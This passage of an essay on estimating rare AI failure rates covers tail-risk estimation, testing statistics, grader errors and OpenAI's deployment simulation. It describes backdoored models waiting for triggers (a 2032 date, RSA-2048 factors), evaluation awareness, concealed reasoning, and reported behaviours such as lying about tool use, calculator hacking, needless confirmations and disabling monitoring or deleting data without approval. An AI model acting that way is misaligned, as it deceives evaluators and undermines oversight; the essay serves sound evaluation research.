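Mathematicians have proved bounds of this form for learning problems with convex losses, a simpler class that does not include neural networks. Christiano expects neural networks to behave similarly but does not prove it. The argument also requires that AI systems be unable to corrupt their own training or quickly take resources from humans.

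A low-stakes situation can still be unsafe. Christiano imagines a world where every large change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. If people can't understand what the AI is doing, things could get steadily worse without any single step causing alarm. A limit on the failure rate would not help much, because graders won't count a step as a failure if they don't recognise it as harmful.

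### Harm that nobody can undo

Two faults can have the same average cost but different worst cases. Suppose one loses $1 on every reply, and the other has a one-in-a-billion chance of losing $1 billion on each reply. A developer who notices the first fault after a million replies has lost $1 million and can fix it. With the second, the developer may notice nothing until the whole $1 billion is lost. If the harm were human extinction, no one could retrain the model afterward.

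Training can miss rare failures just as testing can because, as Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, some AI systems may handle many more inputs in deployment than in training. A disastrous action with a one-in-a-billion chance per task has about a 1% chance of occurring in ten million training tasks, but would be expected to occur ten times in ten billion deployment tasks.

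That calculation assumes that the risk is the same in both places. Researchers also worry about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can do something else when it gets the chance. Hilton's example is a model that checks every input for signs that the year is 2032 and does exactly what its developers want until it finds them.

An evaluator who tests this model on ordinary traffic in 2026 could accurately measure a failure rate of zero. In 2032, inputs that used to be very improbable become common, so no modest value of K describes the change. Every copy of the model would change its behaviour at about the same time, so this is also a common-cause failure.

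### A distribution wide enough for every input

In 2024 Mark Xu proposed a response to this problem in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI alignment. Testers would define a very broad distribution of inputs and estimate the probability of a catastrophe across it, rather than search for a particular input that makes the model misbehave. Wu and Hilton describe the aim as a distribution "wide enough" to give any possible deployment input some probability, however small.

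Suppose the wide distribution W gives every input the model might meet a probability of at least δ. If the catastrophe rate under W is at most ε, then every such input has an elicitation probability of at most ε/δ. An estimate of the average rate therefore limits the worst case if ε is much smaller than δ.

Hilton explains how testers might build such a distribution for the model that waits for 2032. Changing the dates on old newspaper articles may not fool the model, because it could notice that other details don't fit. The testers don't know who will be president in 2032, but they can fill in the name and other such details at random. Suppose an article convinces the model only if five of these details look right, and each random choice has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of looking right. Then one article in 10¹⁵ would convince the model.

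Random sampling would almost certainly never produce that article, so the proposal depends on methods that can estimate the probability from the model's internal workings without finding an input that fails. If the estimate were worryingly high, developers could train the model to lower it. In a later version of the plan, described in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, developers also adjust the input distribution to make a catastrophe as likely as possible while training the model to make it less likely.

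One of several objections, some of which ARC raises itself, is that a wide distribution contains a lot of nonsense. Sampling all inputs with equal probability would cover everything, but the few catastrophic inputs among them might look nothing like those the model would meet in use. Making the model safer on nonsense might help in practice, but it isn't guaranteed to.

A safe model could also fail the test by accident. Wu and Hilton say that testers would need a definition of catastrophe so demanding that a model could not meet it by accident. Xu argues that catastrophic actions are so complex that a model is unlikely to take them by accident, so a model that plans them should take them at a much higher rate. For a model that samples its replies, the accidental rate would still not be exactly zero, so testers would need a cutoff between that rate and the rate of a model that is waiting for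 an opportunity to cause a catastrophe.

David Matolcsi, who used to work on ARC's research, is pessimistic about the whole approach. He argues in *Low Probability Estimation* that it is very hard to describe a complex distribution in which every sample is realistic. It may be harder still to predict that a model would misbehave somewhere in that distribution when nobody can name an input that would cause it.

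Correlations in the real world are another difficulty. Matolcsi imagines a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 samples. If the properties are independent, all three occur together with a probability of 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, the probability is 2 × 10⁻⁴, 25 million times higher. Examining the model's internal workings may not reveal which figure is closer to the truth, because the correlation depends on what people write.

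Training a model against the estimate may also teach it to lower the estimate without becoming safer. The Alignment Research Center raises the related problem that a smarter model might find ways to fool the detector that classifies outputs as catastrophic.

The hardest case may be a trigger that testers cannot write down. In an example that Matolcsi credits to Christiano, a model behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody was known to have factored when Matolcsi wrote. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, but a tester guessing at random has practically no chance of finding them. The estimated probability of catastrophe would be so low that training would probably not remove the behaviour.

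Hilton suggests that such cases might be handled by describing a distribution without being able to sample from it. His example is the set of inputs for which a cryptographic function returns a long string of zeros. Testers could perhaps describe "messages that contain the factors of RSA-2048" in the same way, but they would have to think of that trigger first, and a model could have any of an enormous number of others.

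Xu accepts that testers will miss inputs they don't know about or can't construct. ARC hopes to understand future inputs as well as the AI does, so that the estimate includes any opportunity the model can anticipate. After a year at ARC, Matolcsi still could not explain one version of this standard, under which the estimate should reflect what the training process "knows".

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent account by a researcher there, says the center has spent very little time on realistic input distributions. The researcher accepts that some facts, such as how often people ask for homework help, have to come from data. He thinks relying on data is acceptable here because training may have shaped a model to fool its evaluators, while nothing has shaped the world's traffic to do so. That seems reasonable for homework questions, but less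 so for attackers, who choose their messages to get past safeguards.

### Joining prohibitions to rates

A mixed specification prohibits some harms absolutely and limits the rate of others. Specification writers could use a distinction from the Alignment Research Center to choose which harms to prohibit. It calls a behaviour catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world, such as destroying all life on Earth. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is undesirable but not catastrophic in this sense.

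A developer could write a mixed specification for an AI assistant that answers questions and makes payments:

| Requirement | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The payment software rejects any transfer above $10,000, whatever the model requests | Every single large transfer | Many smaller transfers |
| For every input, the chance of usable instructions for a mass-casualty weapon is below 10⁻¹² per reply | Attackers who choose their own wording | Plans pieced together from replies that are harmless on their own |
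| Each month, fewer than 1 in 100,000 replies give dangerous medical advice | Ordinary mistakes in ordinary use | Rare prompts and sudden changes in traffic |
| The chance that more than 1,000 deployments fail on the same day is below 1 in a million per year | Faulty updates and other shared causes | Small, separate failures |

The first requirement can be absolute because ordinary software enforces it, regardless of the model's random sampling. This works for actions a simple rule can recognise, but not for harmful instructions, which a model can word in many ways.

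The second requirement limits the probability of failure on even the worst possible prompt, so it holds however the traffic changes. If the assistant sent 365 billion replies a year and every one went to an attacker using that prompt, the expected number of failures would still be below 0.4 a year. Proving that an assistant meets this requirement is much harder than proving a limit on failures in ordinary traffic. Emde and colleagues' filter relies on a narrow permitted subject, which a general assistant does not have. For such an assistant, a prohibition like those in Claude's constitution is a goal of training, and the developer has no comparable proof that the model meets it.

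Unlike a ban on all mistakes, the third requirement lets a developer accept occasional mistakes in return for useful medical advice. But better medical advice does not make up for breaking the second requirement. This is the main practical difference between a mixed specification and a single limit on expected harm, where enough improvement in common cases could offset a higher risk of catastrophe.

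For some harms, the right kind of limit depends on how many occur at once. A limit on the rate makes sense for separate accidents in which a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, but a software update that could make a million cars hit pedestrians on the same morning calls for something much closer to a prohibition.

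## How many tests a low rate requires, and what grading errors do

The most direct way to check a limit on the failure rate is to sample conversations and count the failures. When failures are rare, the count will often be zero, and the developer then has to work out how strong the evidence is that the rate is below the limit.

### The rule of three

If each conversation fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n conversations are all clean is

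(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np).

If a system fails each test independently with probability p, the probability of no failures in n tests is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np = ln 20, or almost exactly 3. A system with a failure rate above 3/n would therefore pass all n tests less than 5% of the time. When n tests produce no failures, statisticians say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/n, and they call this the rule of three.

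If a million test conversations contain no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as three per million at 95% confidence, which is 3,000 failures a day for a chatbot that has a billion conversations a day. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion takes three billion conversations without a failure, and 99% confidence takes 4.6 billion. Any failures in the sample also increase the number needed. With one failure, 95% confidence takes 4.7 billion conversations, and with ten it takes 17 billion.

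A system that only just meets the limit will nearly always fail this test. If its true rate is half the limit, it has a 22% chance of completing three billion conversations without a failure. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. After a failed test, a developer may adjust the model slightly and try again. If the system's rate stays exactly at the limit, it has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts, so an auditor needs to know about the failed attempts too.

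### What engineers concluded about flight software

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago, because their limit for catastrophic failures is also one in a billion per flight hour. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a computer runs for ten billion hours on average before it fails, or about 1.14 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait about 114 years on average to see the first failure.

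Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the falling failure rate. For one program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

Alternatively, several teams can write the same program separately, and the system can use the output most versions agree on. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, independently, two of them fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing cannot easily rule out such correlated failures in very reliable software. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours, joint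 failures are a thousand times more common than if they were independent, but a century of testing would probably show none.

AI developers who add a classifier to a trained model rely on a similar multiplication. Suppose the model writes a harmful reply once in 100,000 times and the classifier misses one harmful reply in 1,000. The combined rate is one in 100 million only if the classifier does equally well on the harmful replies that got past the model's training. A jailbreak that disguises a request may get past both the training and the classifier.

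Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which start from an observer's prior belief and update it with each result. For an observer with no prior opinion, the chance that a system with t₀ hours of clean running will last another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The system therefore has a 50% chance of lasting as long again. By the same reasoning, after a million clean conversations the chatbot has only about a one-in-1,000 chance of getting through its next billion without a failure.

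Regulators have mostly responded by not requiring such numbers for software. Littlewood and Strigini quote aviation guidance that set no numerical limit on software errors because no method could check one with enough confidence. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, engineers were never to assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reliability required.

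Developers can test chatbots quickly and in parallel, which is an advantage over flight computers. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if each input took a tenth of a second to test. A company that serves a billion conversations a day could generate three billion test conversations with three days of its computing capacity. But somebody has to judge whether each reply is acceptable. At a minute per conversation, that would occupy 25,000 people for a year.

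### The miles a driverless car needs

In the United States, about 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show with 95% confidence that they match or beat that rate.

| What the test should show | Miles | Time for 100 cars driving nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| Injury rate no higher than human drivers', if nobody is injured | 3.9 million | 2 months |
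| Death rate no higher than human drivers', if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Death rate 20% below human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 500 years |

The figure of 275 million miles again comes from the rule of three, as 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, detecting the difference would take 215 billion miles.

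By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is close to 275 million, but the company says it still has too few for a statistically significant result on deaths. It has enough for more common outcomes. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about three crashes instead of 58.

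Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large reduction. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. The researchers sorted the companies' crash reports by hand and judged only 22% of 736 crashes serious enough for the comparison, and including the minor ones would have made the cars look far worse.

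An AI developer can likewise count a milder failure that happens more often. This works well for cars because injuries and deaths come from the same crashes. It may work badly for a chatbot, since a model that often gives poor medical advice may never help anyone build a weapon, and the reverse is possible too.

Waymo also pools the miles driven by successive software releases, because splitting them would weaken the statistics. A chatbot developer who pools tests of an old model and a new one has to assume the new one is no more dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a bug fix can introduce a worse fault, and that only a long run without failures after the fix can give much confidence that it hasn't. Retraining a neural network can change its replies to many inputs at once, so failure-free tests from before the retraining are even weaker evidence that the new model is safe.

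### Evidence from outside the tests

People judge a system by more than its test results. Knowing how engineers designed it can justify confidence before testing begins, which reduces the number of tests needed.

A simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's model shows by how much. Suppose an observer finds the design evidence as convincing as b clean tests. After n real clean tests, the observer can be 95% sure that the failure rate is below

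3 / (b + n).

To reach a rate of one in a billion with a million real tests, the design evidence must count as 2.999 billion tests. The real tests then add almost nothing, and the argument depends on whether the design evidence deserves that much weight.

Littlewood and Strigini doubt that it usually does. If a company's method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no other information should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe products in a row, the chance that the next one falls short is therefore one in 12. A mathematical proof can rule out some faults, but it applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but Littlewood and Strigini don't expect a dramatic improvement.

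For a neural network, much of this evidence is weaker. Programmers do not write the rules a network follows, so an inspector has no detailed design to check. A developer's earlier models provide a track record, but a new model may have abilities they lacked, and those abilities may be the reason for testing it. Engineers can test a bridge with a heavier load than it will ever carry and infer that lighter loads are safe, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no such measure of stress. Language models seem to have the same problem, since Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a prompt can change the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

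The strongest design evidence may concern the parts around the network. Inspectors can check ordinary code that rejects large payments, and a filter like Emde and colleagues' has a mathematical bound, though only for a narrow subject. Research on a network's internal workings could provide evidence about the network itself, but researchers have no agreed way to convert such findings into a number of clean tests. Methods that extrapolate from the worst test results, or estimate tiny probabilities from the network's internal workings, are meant to avoid the need for billions of samples.

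### A million replies may not be a million tests

The rule of three requires independent tests drawn from the deployment distribution. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 prompts and samples 1,000 replies to each. If all million replies are clean, the rule seems to limit the failure rate to three per million. But suppose the model always fails on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the others. There is a 90% chance that the developer's 1,000 prompts include none that fail. All million replies would then be clean, although the true failure rate is 100 per million, 33 times the supposed limit. Testing a million different prompts would have produced about a hundred failures.

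Sampling many replies to a single prompt is a good way to estimate that prompt's elicitation probability, but a developer learns more about the average rate across prompts by sampling one reply to each of many prompts.

Shared templates cause a milder version of the same problem. If n tests come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, their effective number is roughly

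n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

For a million clean tests built from 10,000 templates, with 100 variations of each, this gives:

| Correlation within a template | Effective number of tests | Approximate 95% limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 333,000 |
| 0.1 | 92,000 | 1 in 31,000 |
| 0.5 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,600 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 |

A test record with no failures contains no information about ρ, because all the results are the same. A cautious evaluator can count each template once, or estimate ρ from milder failures and hope that the serious ones cluster in the same way.

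Conversations are also grouped by user. If a developer studies every conversation from 10,000 volunteers, a few heavy users with similar requests may supply much of the data. Drawing conversations at random from all of a month's traffic avoids this problem, though the result applies only to that month.

### When harmless replies outnumber harmful ones

Developers cannot pay people to read billions of conversations, so they use AI models as graders. Suppose that one reply in 100,000 is harmful, and that a grader catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000. In ten million replies it finds:

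| | Replies | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | about 1,000 |
| All | 10,000,000 | about 1,090 |

The grader flags about 11 replies per 100,000 as harmful, eleven times the true rate, and only about 8% of those flags are correct. It would flag 10 per 100,000 even if the system never produced a harmful reply. If the developer halved the true rate, the flagged rate would fall by only about 4%, so the work might appear to have achieved nothing.

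People can remove most false alarms by reading the flagged replies. In a test of three billion conversations, this grader would raise about 300,000 false alarms. Reading them at a minute each would take 5,000 hours, which is feasible for a large company.

Missed cases are harder to find. The ten harmful replies that the grader missed are among nearly ten million others, so a person who read 10,000 of the unflagged replies at random would have a 99% chance of finding none. If the grader misses a tenth of all failures at random, the developer needs only about 11% more tests. But if it misses every harmful reply written in a particular code or language, no number of tests with that grader can reveal how common those replies are.

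Adding a second grader and counting only the replies that both flag would cut false alarms to one in 100 million if the graders' mistakes were independent. They may not be, because some inputs are harder than others, as Littlewood and Strigini point out for programs written by separate teams. A harmless question about poisons that confuses one grader is likely to confuse another, especially if both are versions of the same model.

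### Correcting the reported rate

A developer who knows the grader's error rates can correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. For harmful replies it is

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

In the example, (0.000109 − 0.0001) / (0.9 − 0.0001) gives back the true rate of one in 100,000.

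In practice the developer has to estimate both error rates from a calibration set, a collection of replies that people have already labelled. With 10,000 harmless replies in that set, the expected number of false alarms is one, but the actual number varies by chance:

| False alarms in the calibration set | Chance | Corrected rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 12 |
| 1 | 37% | 1 |
| 2 | 18% | −10 |
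| 3 or more | 8% | −21 or lower |

The formula produces an impossible negative rate more than a quarter of the time, because the true rate is a small difference between two larger numbers, and a small error in either one can be larger than the true rate itself. Estimating the true rate to within 20% would take about 120 million labelled harmless replies, even if the developer knew the reported rate and the catch rate exactly. For a failure that occurs in 10% of replies, the same 10,000 labels would be plenty, because an error of one in 10,000 in the false-alarm rate would hardly change the answer.

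*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* also gives a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the judge's error rates, and a way to choose calibration examples that narrows the interval. When failures are very rare, most of the calibration examples should be harmless replies, because most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate.

A large calibration set can still mislead if its replies differ from those in the test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a grader is equally reliable on different models. Suppose a new model writes more technical answers, and the grader wrongly flags two in 10,000 of its harmless replies instead of one. If the developer applies the old correction, they will estimate a true rate of one in 100,000 as 12 in 100,000. Calibrating separately for each model avoids that error. However,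 the labelled examples may still differ from what the model writes during the test, and the paper's diagnostic checks would not detect the resulting bias.

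## Replaying real conversations to predict a new model's failure rates

Before release, a new model has no real conversations to sample, so a developer can instead take conversations that people had with the previous model and generate the new model's answers to them. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, June 2026) tests the method on a series of GPT-5 models by comparing its forecasts with what happened after release.

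### How a replay works

The procedure has six steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, after removing account links and identifying details.
2. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
3. Generate the next reply with the new model.
4. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
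5. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
6. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare.

If h is a conversation up to the user's latest message, the forecast for one kind of misbehaviour is

Σ D_old(h) × p_sim(h),

where D_old(h) is the share of h in the old traffic and p_sim(h) is the new model's elicitation probability in the test environment. The true rate after release is Σ D_new(h) × p_real(h). A forecast can therefore be wrong because people start asking different things, or because the model behaves differently in the test environment and in the real product.

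Each replay produces only one reply. The user's next message in the old conversation responded to the old model, so it may not fit what the new model wrote. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement.

Fixing the graders in advance stops a developer from changing what counts as a failure after seeing the results, but it does not make the graders accurate. If a grader wrongly flags the same share of harmless replies before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even if most of the flags are mistakes.

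### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the "Thinking" versions that reason before replying. They forecast GPT-5.4's rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and the rest were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results.

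They compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, which cover nine of the kinds of disallowed content. The other assumes that every rate will match the previous model's.

The simulation was better than the hard prompts at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Over three releases, 13 of the 27 rates that both methods covered changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them (92%) and the hard prompts for seven (54%). However, three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where no model failed any of the prompts, so the scores could not predict a rise or fall. Excluding extremism, the simulation got nine of ten right and the hard prompts seven. Over all 27 rates, including those that barely moved, the simulation got 20 right and the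 hard prompts 16.

At first sight, the simulation also predicted the size of the rates well. Across 60 category-release pairs, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or 6.7.

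But some of these behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and almost any sensible forecast will capture that difference. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that just repeats GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the previous model's rates, and the data did not support it. They scored each forecast p by how improbable it made the observed count, using

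−[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N,

where K is the number of bad replies among N. A lower score is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
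| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The score gives more weight to common behaviours, so a few of them largely determined the result. The simulation gained most by correctly predicting that the rate of lying about tools would triple. It lost about as much on fabricated facts, and most of its remaining deficit came from calculator hacking.

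Williams and colleagues emphasise that the simulation came closer to the new model's actual rates than the old rates did in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times. Developers most need to foresee large changes, but nobody knows before release which categories will have them. The comparison also favours the simulation, because the old rates are by definition off by a factor of at least 1.5 in all 11. In the other nine categories, where the old rates were necessarily close, the simulation was closer in only three.

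### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. Jayjader, a forum user, quotes an OpenAI post attributing it to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool.

Calculator hacking was both the method's best success and its worst failure. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5 conversations with GPT-5.1, their automated audit identified it as a new kind of misbehaviour, although it had not occurred in the original conversations, so an audit before release would have found it. But for GPT-5.4, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. A developer with a limit of ten per 100,000 would have released the model expecting to meet the limit easily, and then exceeded it more than threefold.

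The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues had calculated that a new behaviour occurring in about three replies per 100,000 would appear about 20 times in their sample. They assumed that the audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times. The only evidence for that assumption is calculator hacking, which was fairly common in GPT-5.1.

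### When the forecasts were made

OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as preregistered, but the final ones were registered after the model's release. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After it, they made the simulation more realistic, registered new forecasts on 20 April, and first looked at the real rates the next day. They then found two mistakes in their comparison figures, and correcting them made the simulation look worse.

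| Version | Categories where it beat GPT-5.2's rates | Categories where it beat the hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, before seeing outcomes | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Final, after corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

Here p is the probability of an average score at least this favourable if the simulation had no real advantage. The forecasts made before release did not significantly beat either alternative. Williams and colleagues say even the final p of 0.047 should not count as confirming their hypothesis, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

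### Separating a poor simulation from changed traffic

After GPT-5.4 was deployed, Williams and colleagues replayed its real conversations with the same model to find out why their forecasts were off. The model and the mix of conversations were the same as in real use, so any difference between the replayed and real failure rates had to come from the test environment or chance. Comparing this replay with the original forecast, which used GPT-5.2's conversations, isolates the effect of using older conversations.

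Suppose a behaviour occurs in 20 of every 100,000 real replies. A replay of GPT-5.4's own conversations gives 10, and a replay of GPT-5.2's gives 15. Then

forecast / real rate = (15 / 10) × (10 / 20) = 0.75.

The older traffic raises the rate by half and the test environment halves it. The forecast is only a quarter too low because the errors partly cancel.

In the actual data, the test environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the test software generated replies differently from the software behind ChatGPT, a mismatch they have since fixed. This is encouraging because a developer can improve its test environment but has little control over what people ask.

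A developer can also remove some of the bias by comparing the new model's simulated rate with the old model's simulated rate. For harassment, the new model's forecast of 36.5 per 100,000 was far below GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0. But when Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.2 on its own conversations, they got only 37.6. The simulation underestimated harassment for both models, and the difference between the two simulated rates was close to zero. The real rate actually rose by 13%. This correction works only if the environment distorts both models' behaviour by about the same factor.

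Rates also changed while the same model was in use. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates for the earlier models and found that rates typically varied more within one model's period of use than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Users' behaviour varied during these periods, and OpenAI also updated the models' standing instructions. A forecast that is right for a model's first month could therefore be wrong for its third, so a specification that sets a monthly limit needs a forecast for each month. Williams and colleagues now think they should have used only the most recent conversations.

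### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in real use. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that this recognition, called evaluation awareness, had already influenced the results of some alignment tests. If a model misbehaved in 1 in 1,000 real conversations but never when it recognised a test, any test it always recognised would give a failure rate of zero, no matter how many prompts the test used.

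Real conversations give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own work and decide whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched its chain of thought (its written reasoning) for statements that it was in an alignment test and for "metagaming" (reasoning about how someone would grade or monitor it).

| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Ordinary tests |
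|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

GPT-5.2 recognized many ordinary tests by their exam-style questions or requests to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations that it mistook for tests often involved schoolwork or users trying out what the model could do.

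The two measures based on reasoning were somewhat lower in simulation than in real use. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one reply attributed the gap to tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that changed after the model last read it. These surprises make a model suspicious, and they may be less common in simulations without simulated tools.

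Similar rates do not prove that a model cannot tell simulated conversations from real ones. GPT-5.2 had to separate tests from ordinary use, which is a different task from spotting a replay. A model could look for a subtler sign, such as a search tool that returns out-of-date results. Replays would also miss the hypothetical model that waits for 2032, because no conversation from 2026 contains the signs it is waiting for.

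### Replaying the work of coding agents

A coding agent may run commands, edit files and send network requests hundreds of times in one task. Replaying such a task with live tools could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict, such as deleting someone's data. Without working tools, though, the replay soon stops resembling the original.

Williams and colleagues had another language model write the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model could consult the original transcript, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of network services. It could also run commands on the copied code and return the real output.

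To measure realism, they showed GPT-5.4 the real ending of a task and a simulated one, and asked which was real. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4 was both the judge and the simulator, so a more capable judge might notice more differences. In later tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge and picked the simulated version about 42% of the time.

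OpenAI has since used these replays to compare models before release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the replays indicated GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously objectionable actions, such as disabling monitoring or deleting data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of real internal use showed increases of similar size.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for actions at that level of severity or above, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance. Neither model received a flag for the highest level, which covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the rate of such flags could still be as high as about one in 18,000 tasks, at 95% confidence.

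Astra's reasoning also showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra might therefore have behaved better partly because it suspected a test. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model's reasoning showed evaluation awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer severe flags.

I find this check reassuring, but it misses suspicions that a model does not write down. OpenAI found that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. This affects the severe flags as well as the awareness figures, since the graders rely on that reasoning to identify misbehaviour too.

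### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI now publishes forecasts for ChatGPT in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) called the method "still experimental" and said some estimates had significant biases. The forecasts covered the model alone, so OpenAI expected lower failure rates in the product, where other safeguards block some replies.

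By July, OpenAI was more confident. It forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5, but about 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 40% fewer unacceptable replies about mental health. It found no calculator hacking in the simulation. To measure the error from the test environment, OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

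OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and it did not adjust for testing many categories. On average, up to one in ten unchanged categories would therefore appear to have changed.

The July card does not compare the April forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates because, OpenAI explains, it had changed the simulation too much for a fair comparison to be feasible. In April, OpenAI forecast 56 harassment violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5. In July, it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet found no significant difference in harassment between the two models. Most of the drop must therefore come from changes in how OpenAI measured harassment.

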